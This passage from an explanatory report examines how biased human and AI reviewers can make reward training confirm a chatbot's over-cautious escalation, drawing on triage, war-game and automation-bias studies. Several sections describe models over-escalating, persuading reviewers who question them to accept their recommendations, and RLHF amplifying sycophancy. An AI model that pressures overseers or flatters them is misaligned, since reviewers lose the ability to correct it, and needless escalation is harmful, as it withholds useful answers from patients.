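Suppose that, for a message the chatbot should answer, each reviewer independently prefers escalation with a probability of 60%. A majority of three prefers it if all three do, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648, or 65%. For any odd number n of reviewers, the probability is the sum of

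C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of n.

| Reviewers voting | Chance that the majority prefers escalation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |

If each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with enough of them the chance approaches 100%. This follows from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also shows that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

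The rate of agreement between reviewers cannot show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Two reviewers who each prefer escalation with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. Reviewers therefore agree on 82% of cases whether they choose the right answer 90% of the time or the wrong answer 90% of the time. If the 90% falls to 60%, they agree on only 52% of cases, so a developer might dismiss the disagreement as noise and hire more reviewers to average it out.

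Discarding disputed cases makes the bias worse, even though the remaining data would look more reliable. Suppose the developer keeps only the messages on which three reviewers agree. All three favour escalation with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the reply with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so 77% of the remaining messages are labelled in favour of escalation, compared with 60% of the original judgments.

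### Which way clinicians err

In the largest study of nurses' triage errors, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. The study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared the rating nurses gave each patient on arrival, on a five-level scale, with the care the patient went on to receive. For example, a level 2 or 3 rating counted as over-triage if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of resource, such as a blood test and a scan.

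The imbalance remains when only large errors count. In 7.0% of visits the nurse chose level 2 or 3 for someone who needed no resources, and in 1.1% the nurse seriously underrated the patient. The pattern reverses among the sickest patients. Nurses underrated 60.9% of those who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, mostly by choosing level 2 instead of level 1. A developer who hired these nurses to review a triage model might get feedback that is too cautious about mild cases and not cautious enough about the most serious ones. Some chatbots err in the same two directions, as ChatGPT Health did in the test.

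These figures measure the nurses' bias only roughly. The researchers knew what care each patient had needed, while the nurse had to guess within minutes. A nurse who sensibly weighs the risk of over-triage against that of under-triage will overrate many patients who turn out to be well. The standard also depends partly on the rating. Sax and colleagues suggest that poor sorting of low-risk patients may have influenced how many tests physicians ordered. If a high rating leads to extra tests, those tests make the rating look correct, and the true rate of over-triage is higher than 28.9%.

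Nurses have reason to fear under-triage, though the harm depends on the illness. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, compared under-triaged patients with correctly triaged ones. Physicians ordered medication 33 minutes later for under-triaged patients with a torn aorta, and 18 minutes later for those with bleeding around the brain. For one serious type of heart attack, they found no significant delay in ordering the key tests, probably because departments perform a heart tracing quickly whatever the triage level. A reviewer who applies the same extra caution to every complaint is therefore more cautious than the risk justifies for some of them.

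Other departments using the same scale report very different errors. In a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* found over-triage of 65.5% and under-triage of 1.3%. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* reports 63% accuracy in its own setting, with 23.6% under-triage, which leaves about 13% for over-triage. The studies define errors differently, so the sizes are not comparable, but over-triage was the more common error in the first and under-triage in the second. Even among the California hospitals, which all used one definition, the over-triage rate differed 2.5-fold between sites. The developer therefore cannot assume that nurses in general over-triage and must test the ones who will do the reviewing.

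Doctors without triage training can lean the opposite way from a model. Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, turned 124 cases from one day at a German emergency department into short written descriptions. Trained staff agreed on the correct triage level for each. Four junior doctors from the department with no formal triage training and several models rated the same cases.

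ChatGPT running on GPT-4 gave the most urgent rating to 12.5% of cases, compared with the trained staff's 4%, and almost never used the least urgent one. The doctors also overused the most urgent rating, but they put 17.3% of cases in the least urgent category, compared with the staff's 7.3%. Overall, the doctors under-triaged more often than they over-triaged, although Srirag and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models over-triage as untrained physicians do.

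ChatGPT and the doctors agreed with the trained staff about equally well (0.67 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they made different errors. Choosing the better of the two ratings in each case would have raised agreement to 0.84. A developer who compared only the overall scores would miss that the doctors could correct some of the model's errors. When the doctors saw ChatGPT's answers, their agreement rose only to 0.70, a gain that could be due to chance, so they seldom recognised which rating was better.

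The study had only four doctors and used models that are now out of date, so a developer cannot use it to predict what today's reviewers would do. It is still a real case in which reviewers and a model did not share a bias. The psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues suggests that reviewers may share the bias, since its clinicians often chose a more urgent level than the preset labels. None of these studies trained a model on the clinicians' judgments, so they are direct evidence of the reviewers' leanings but only indirect evidence of the effect of their feedback.

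### Hawkish biases among security experts

Reviewers of military advice might lean towards escalation for psychological reasons. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that political leaders do. They listed the decision biases that psychologists had found over four decades and concluded that all of them favour hawks, who are more inclined to suspicion and force than to concession.

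One bias is that people tend to gamble to avoid a loss. Offered a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the gamble costs $900 on average. A government that is losing a war faces a similar choice between accepting defeat and fighting on for a small chance of recovery. People also tend to explain an opponent's hostile acts by the opponent's character instead of the situation, which makes a defensive move look like aggression. They value a concession less because the other side offered it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government less favourably when they believed it came from the Palestinians. People also overrate their own side's chances, so both governments in a crisis can expect to win.

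Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that hawks are sometimes right, as British hawks were about Germany before the Second World War. Their argument also has weaknesses. The same fear of losses can make a leader who is content with the present situation unwilling to risk war, and leaders can be overconfident about negotiations as well as battles. Listing biases also doesn't establish how strongly each acts in a real crisis, or whether the dovish effects outweigh the hawkish ones.

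Some international relations scholars also doubted that individual biases persist in group decisions. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this with three large experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). Groups showed three of these biases about as strongly as individuals did, and diverse groups did little better than groups of similar people. These results fit the arithmetic of majority votes, but the experiments involved foreign-policy choices, not reviews of a model's answers.

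*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses a war game to make the most direct comparison of security experts with models. The latest version includes 214 national security experts in 48 teams, while an earlier published version included 107 in 21 teams, which is why accounts of the study differ. The teams advised a fictional US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams playing the same game.

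The experts and the models often made similar choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The differences went in both directions, since all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

The researchers also classified each team's moves by counting aggressive and de-escalating actions. Of the expert teams that de-escalated at first, 65% turned aggressive after the misfire. The models' figures ranged from 73% for GPT-4 to 86% for GPT-4o, though the margins of uncertainty touch or overlap.

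Corrections from these experts would pull the models towards the experts' choices, but nobody can tell whether this would correct a bias, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. A 65% rate of aggression might be excessive, or it might be a sound response to a dangerous situation. The president's instructions did, however, rank three goals: protecting American personnel, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation. To use the game to test reviewers, the developer would have to decide in advance which actions best serve those goals in each version of the crisis. The experts could not make that decision alone, because most of them shared an American perspective.

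### Telling values from mistakes

A reviewer who escalates far more than the rule allows might not be making mistakes. A result that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) explains why watching the reviewer cannot settle this. They describe behaviour as depending on two unknowns, what a person wants and how the person turns wants into choices, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

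Suppose that a reviewer escalates every message whose draft has less than a 90% chance of being right. At least three explanations fit.

| What the reviewer thinks a wrong reply costs, in nurse reviews | How the reviewer estimates the draft's chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 10 | accurately |
| 4 | 15 percentage points too low |
| 2 | 40 percentage points too low |

A reviewer with a cost of 10 and accurate estimates stops escalating at 90%. A reviewer with a cost of 4 has a threshold of 75%, but stops at the same point if they take a true 90% for 75%. So does a reviewer with a cost of 2, whose threshold is 50%, if they take a true 90% for 50%. All three would make the same choice on every message, so collecting more of their choices cannot distinguish them.

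Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the difficulty is general, because any set of wants can lead to any behaviour, given some way of making decisions. The same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wants what they choose, from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option, or from someone who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, would probably not lead to a realistic account of a person, and might lead away from one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. They proved that absurd explanations like these are almost as simple as the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account, with the person's particular values and weaknesses, is likely to be longer.

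A developer can avoid this result by adding assumptions, but they have to come from outside the observed behaviour. The usual assumption in RLHF, that reviewers' errors are random, is false when reviewers share a bias. A developer might instead assume that people judge well in easy cases, then look for departures from that pattern in hard ones. Another option is to trust what reviewers endorse after calm reflection.

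For the chatbot, the most useful extra step is to ask each reviewer separately how likely the draft is to be right and whether to send it. Yamin and colleagues separated the same two things in models. If a reviewer gives a draft a 90% chance of being right, agrees that the ratio is 4 and still escalates, the reviewer is not applying the agreed costs. If the reviewer says 75% when such drafts are right 90% of the time, the estimate is wrong. This works only if reviewers report their estimates honestly, but assuming that is much weaker than assuming that their average choice is correct.

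The agreed cost ratio is also an assumption of this kind, and a nurse who sincerely believes in a ratio of 10 will fail the test. Training would spread that nurse's preference for escalation whatever its cause, so the prediction of a confirming effect still holds, but the remedy depends on the cause. Showing reviewers how often the drafts turn out to be right can correct a poor estimate, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the agreed ratio puts patients at risk.

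### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

The test assumes that a reviewer has a stable leaning to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often untrue. The researchers searched two public sets of human ratings for cases in which the same person had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards as harmless in one wording and maximally harmful in another. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

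This instability matters more because it was linked to lower ratings of harm. In the data on harmful requests, people with above-average inconsistency rated harm about 13 points lower than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Personal characteristics such as age and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot use them to screen for it when hiring.

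This evidence concerns harm ratings and applies to urgency only by analogy, but it suggests that a routine quality check could introduce a bias. If the inconsistent nurses are also the ones who escalate less, a developer who drops them will be left with a more consistent group that escalates more. The developer should run the reviewer test before and after removing anyone, and compare the direction of errors as well as their number. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

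Consistency checks also miss reviewers who always take "safe" to mean "more urgent," because those reviewers give the same answer every time. Only testing them on cases with known answers reveals the bias.

A reviewer's leaning may also change during a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how strain at work could cause this. Staff at a labelling contractor might classify disturbing material in the morning and carry the strain into comparing a chatbot's answers in the afternoon. If many of them have bad days together, their judgments contain fewer independent opinions than there are reviewers.

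The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan to test it but has no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare answers. A developer can test the hypothesis with little extra work by placing a few of the test messages at the start and end of shifts and recording what each reviewer did beforehand.

### AI reviewers with common blind spots

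Research on the review of scientific papers suggests that if a developer replaced nurses who lean towards escalation with a panel of AI models from different companies, the panel would contain far fewer independent opinions than members. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, and compared them with the human reviewers. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. Together, the eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Even combined, they missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that humans had pointed out.

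After the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues also had nine models play the official who makes the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

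That study measures errors against human opinion, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be points on which the models were right and the humans wrong. But the correlation also appears elsewhere. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so more accurate judges may also be less independent.

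Some of this may reflect hard questions more than shared blind spots. Zinner (2026) reports in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published analysis of about 28,000 test items, that a measure of agreement between models fell from 0.50 to roughly zero after adjusting for each item's difficulty. A smaller follow-up still found a slight tendency to fail together. For a developer, the direction of the failures matters more than their cause. The errors would partly cancel if hard messages made some judges escalate and others reply. But if every judge escalates hard messages, the reward model will learn to do the same, whether the judges share a flaw or just a habit that looks sensible.

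Human reviewers may be losing some independence as well. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that different reviews of the same scientific paper increasingly make the same points. Overlap also rose between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. Undetected chatbot use may therefore explain part of the change, but the study cannot establish the cause.

The developer should therefore test AI judges on the same 200 messages as the nurses and measure the same two error rates. It should score the panel's majority verdict as well as each judge, because a panel of nine that needlessly escalates 60 messages trains the chatbot in much the same way as a single judge who does so.

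## Collecting judgments that the model has not already shaped

In the reviewer test, the telephone-triage nurses needlessly escalated only 12 of 100 messages, but they did not see the chatbot's choices. In everyday review work, nurses usually see the chatbot's answer from the start, and each may handle hundreds of cases a week. Nurses who had no bias when hired can acquire the chatbot's bias this way, and training on their feedback then confirms it.

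### How seeing an answer changes the judgment

One cause is *anchoring*, which keeps people's estimates close to the first figure they see, whoever supplied it. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two resulting errors: acting on a wrong recommendation, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. It affects reviewers who do check the answer, because they tend to find what supports it.

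*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured how much the stated source of a proposed grade affects the grade teachers give. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Either four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh, or only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the grade, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

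The teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade when the harsh grade came from a colleague, and about 0.30 points (22%) further from it when the harsh grade came from an AI. The source of the lenient grade made no significant difference.

The AI label therefore did not cause most of the error. The teachers could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, but many stayed near the 5 they had been shown. Goulas and colleagues write at one point that teachers fully closed the gap when an AI was too lenient, but the average grades they report for those teachers are still 1.8 points from the fair grade. Every teacher saw a proposed grade, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have graded without one.

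Teachers may have deferred to the harsh AI because its strictness made it seem competent. Their ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect, but they gave these ratings after grading, so the evidence is only suggestive. A chatbot that recommends the emergency department might seem thorough in the same way, although nobody has tested this in triage. People can also defer more readily to lenient advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges sentencing violent offences tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light and discount those that were mistakenly heavy.

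Giving reviewers time to check does not necessarily help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate.

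GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants' final accuracy was 74%. A second group, which also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, reached 73%. Participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer without checking it. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence in the wrong ones rose less. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

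If a reviewer who doesn't know the field searches briefly and finds nothing that contradicts the model's answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The problem may be worse for urgent medical advice, because almost any symptom can, in rare cases, point to a serious illness. A reviewer who looks for support for "go to the emergency department" will therefore usually find some.

The experiment's participants were not experts, and none of them researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Some of their misplaced confidence may therefore have come from misleading material online instead of confirmation bias.

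Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and those who exchanged none did best. This may only mean that hard questions led to longer conversations. It would also fit if participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. Deferring in this way gives good answers but poor training data, because every deferred judgment is the model's own answer recorded as the reviewer's.

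### When the reviewer objects

A reviewer who doubts an answer might ask the model to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, GPT-4 apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, and it answered further questions with a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

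Stackpole (2026), writing for Harvard Business Review, gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may count only those who tried to check the model's answers. Downes, who writes about learning technology, objected that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that its task may have had no correct answer. If there was no correct answer, a model that defends its recommendation is not necessarily defending a mistake. The study also classified what the model wrote, so it is better evidence of the pressure on reviewers than of how often they give in.

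Other research found that models yield too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), most models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in conversation than when they compared the two arguments as neutral judges. Giving reasons made a rebuttal more effective, even when the reasoning was flawed. But the most effective casual rebuttal succeeded 84.5% of the time, and a fully argued one 56.1%. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that logical appeals were the most common tactic whether or not users offered corrections. The topic and the choice of model mattered much more than the user's style.

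A developer can't assume that a chatbot will defend its answer or that it will give way when a reviewer disagrees, without testing the model in question. If it defends its answer, a tired nurse may give in. If it gives way, the nurse gains confidence, though the chatbot's agreement is not evidence that the nurse is right. Reviewers should therefore record their judgments before any conversation with the chatbot and check facts in other sources. Walsh reports similar advice from the researchers, who also recommend using AI judges to criticise the model's output, although those judges may miss the same errors as the model.

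### Reviewers who drift towards the model

Having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer protects their judgment on the current case, but they can still learn the model's bias over many cases. Glickman and Sharot showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgments chose it 65% of the time.

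A new group of 50 people then worked with the network. In each of 300 trials, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the trials, the share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

The network exaggerated the original bias because its training labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing in the image predicts the label, always guessing the more common label gives the fewest errors. Random mistakes are therefore harmless only when the labels also contain a strong enough signal. By analogy, a model could exaggerate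 a slight bias among reviewers most on borderline messages, where their judgments are noisiest.

The effect depended on both the network's answers and its label as an AI. People who knowingly saw other people's judgments showed no drift. When the researchers presented the network as a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block, compared with 61.4% when it was labeled as an AI. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

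In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. Asking nurses whether the chatbot affects their judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

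These were quick judgments of images by people with no professional standard to follow, and experienced nurses may be less easily influenced. The researchers also did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they showed each half of a feedback loop but did not run the whole loop repeatedly.

Even a moderate influence could turn corrective feedback into confirming feedback. Suppose that practice nurses working alone would escalate only 8 of the 29 messages that the chatbot escalated needlessly in the reviewer test. If they saw the chatbot's choice first and gave way in a third of disagreements, as people did with the network, they would change their minds on 7 of the other 21 messages. They would then escalate 15 of the 29, just over half, so their comparisons would slightly favour the chatbot's errors.

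### Reviewers who resisted

Some reviewers defer much less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

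In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These rates include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. The adjusted estimates take practice scores into account, but the cadets may have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that military training protected them. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. This information made little difference to the public.

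Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. The figure is probably too high, because the number of trials they analysed is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to have included trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The experiment also tested how well people identify aircraft, and a person who does this well may still choose too hostile a response.

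Stronger evidence that reviewers can resist a model comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers choose which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home or that someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of placement scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

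A technical fault made the tool display wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

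The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to their decisions. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain the second figure. Training the tool on these decisions would have corrected missed risks well but over-escalation only weakly.

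De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers could override the tool. They still heard the caller's account and had access to the original records, which were correct even where the tool had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score without an explanation, so they had no convincing summary to read instead of the records. They also had the authority to disagree. The study could not test these reasons separately, and the researchers ask whether workers who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

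A shortage of staff may also have restrained over-escalation. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because its staff could handle no more. A worker who opened a needless investigation used time that another child might have needed. A nurse who labels training data faces no such limit unless the developer sets one.

### When only some cases receive a check

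The study uses the recalculated score as its standard, but that score is also only a prediction. The researchers also checked which families received services after an investigation. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of the families whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the rest. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for families that the county did not investigate.

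The health service has the same difficulty, because it sees some results of the chatbot's choices and not others.

| What the chatbot did | What the service normally sees |
|---|---|
| Replied correctly | Nothing |
| Replied wrongly | A complaint or a harmed patient |
| Escalated a message that needed a nurse | A nurse who finds a real problem |
| Escalated needlessly | A nurse who answers and closes the case |

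People notice when the chatbot's replies go wrong and when its escalations turn out well, and both seem to show that it should escalate more. Suppose that 30 of its 600 replies were wrong. At the agreed ratio, they are equivalent to 120 nurse reviews, and each may lead to a complaint to a manager. The 250 needless escalations waste the equivalent of 150 reviews, as calculated earlier, but nobody complains about a nurse's polite answer. A developer who adjusts the chatbot after each complaint will make it more cautious, even though its needless escalations already outweigh its wrong replies.

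A nurse who reviews only the escalated messages will also come to expect serious problems far more often than they occur. Of the 400 messages the chatbot escalates, 150 (37.5%) need a nurse. If the 30 messages that received a wrong reply needed one too, the share among all 1,000 messages is 18%. Unless the nurse also judges the chatbot's draft, nobody will learn whether the chatbot could have answered, and messages about rashes might go to a nurse for years after it had become good at answering them.

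Ensign and Friedler (2017) studied a formal version of this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. A predictive policing system sends officers to the areas where it expects crime, and the crimes they discover there become its new data. Ensign and Friedler proved that such a system can keep sending officers to the same areas regardless of the true crime rates.

In a simplified example of this loop, the service checks 100 messages a week and divides the checks between rashes and headaches in proportion to the problems it has found so far. Hidden problems are equally common in both, at 10% of messages, but by chance the service starts with a record of six among rashes and four among headaches. It therefore checks 60 rashes and 40 headaches, and on average finds six more problems among the rashes and four more among the headaches. The record is still split 60% to 40%, so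 the next week's checks are too, and the service could continue for years without learning that the two risks are equal.

If the risks differ, the record exaggerates the difference. Suppose that 10% of rashes and 8% of headaches hide a problem, and that the service starts with five of each on record. Let R and H be the numbers of problems found so far. In each round, the expected increase in R is proportional to 0.10 × R and the expected increase in H to 0.08 × H. Over many small rounds this gives approximately

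R ÷ 5 = (H ÷ 5)^(0.10 ÷ 0.08) = (H ÷ 5)^1.25.

When H reaches 50, R is about 89, so rashes receive 64% of the checks. When H reaches 500, R is about 1,581 and rashes receive 76%. Their share keeps rising towards 100%, although dividing the checks in proportion to the true risks would give rashes only 56%.

Ensign and Friedler found that outside information, in their case crimes reported by residents, weakens the loop without ending it. Patients' complaints would have the same effect for the chatbot, since they arrive whether or not anyone checks a message. Changing the data that the system learned from did end the loop. In the example, the service could divide the number of problems it finds by the number of messages it checks. It would then get rates of about 10% and 8%, however unevenly it had checked.

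The loop preserves whatever pattern the system started with, so it can lead to more caution, but it can also hide emergencies among messages that the chatbot never escalates. The developer has to correct both an outcome record that shows only missed emergencies, which pushes the chatbot towards escalation, and checks that cover only escalated messages, which leave nobody looking for emergencies among the rest.

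### Arranging the review

The most direct protection is to have the nurse judge before seeing the chatbot's answer. The nurse reads the patient's message and records, then enters a level of care. The nurse then sees the chatbot's draft and its choice, and can revise the judgment. The developer keeps both versions, because the chatbot's answer sometimes includes something the nurse missed, but trains on the first unless later evidence supports the change.

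If the extra step adds half a minute to a two-minute review, nurses make a fifth fewer judgments in the same time. The step also works less well for preference comparisons, since nurses cannot compare two drafts without reading them. They can still enter a level of care beforehand, which shows when both drafts recommend more urgent care than they would have chosen.

The developer can measure the chatbot's influence by showing its choice to nurses for a random half of a set of messages and hiding it for the rest. If the influence were as large as in the example, where needless escalations rose from 28% to just over 50%, about 70 independent judgments in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Slow drift needs a different check because it also affects judgments made without seeing the chatbot's choice. The developer can give nurses new test messages every month and see whether they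 escalate more than when they started. Showing them the right answer after each message might also reverse some of the drift, since accurate feedback improved people's judgment in the experiment with moving dots. Once nurses have seen the answers, the developer can't reuse those messages as a test.

Hiding that an answer came from an AI should help somewhat. In the experiments with teachers and faces, people followed wrong answers less when they believed that a person had given them, but the answers still influenced them. Both experiments named a human source, so a developer who leaves the source out may get a different result. Nurses may also recognise the chatbot's style. If they don't, they can't use what they know about its typical mistakes, the way the cadets used what they had read about their adviser. Falsely naming a human source would also deceive staff about their own work.

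To find errors among messages the chatbot did not escalate, the service has to check a random sample of them. Suppose it checks 60 of the 600 replies and finds three wrong. The best estimate is that 30 of the 600 are wrong, but the true number could plausibly be between 6 and 83. Estimating rare errors precisely requires a large sample, and checking it takes nurses away from patients. The service can check more of the message types it is unsure about if it weights each checked message by one divided by its chance of selection. The nurses should also receive these messages mixed with escalated ones, because knowing that the chatbot was confident would influence their judgments.

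For escalated messages, the nurse can record whether the chatbot's draft would have been good enough to send. This shows which escalations were needless without putting any patient at risk.

Following up with patients provides the best evidence but takes the most time and money. Some patients won't respond, and those who do may differ from the rest. Treatment also changes the outcome, so a good result does not show that the escalation was needed. A patient who recovered after seeing a nurse might have done so at home. The service can ask clinicians to compare the chatbot's draft with the eventual diagnosis, ideally without telling them whether the chatbot escalated the case. Advice for a simulated war has no real outcome to follow up, so a developer working on conflict depends much more on judgments that reviewers make before seeing the model's answer.

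## Calculating what training will do with the reviewers' preferences

A developer who knows how often the chatbot escalates and how often the reviewers prefer escalation can use a short calculation to get a first estimate of what training will do. The method comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which shows when training on human comparisons makes a model more sycophantic. Its main theorems about training hold for any feature that an answer can have or lack, including escalation.

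The chatbot escalates 40% of the borderline messages, but the cost rule calls for 15%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the chatbot has a 40% chance of escalating each of these messages. Suppose also that reviewers who compare an answer that escalates with one that replies prefer the escalation 60% of the time, whatever the message.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Let x be the patient's message, y and y′ two possible answers, and r(x, y) the score, or reward, of answer y. The probability P that a reviewer prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

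P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the difference gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)),

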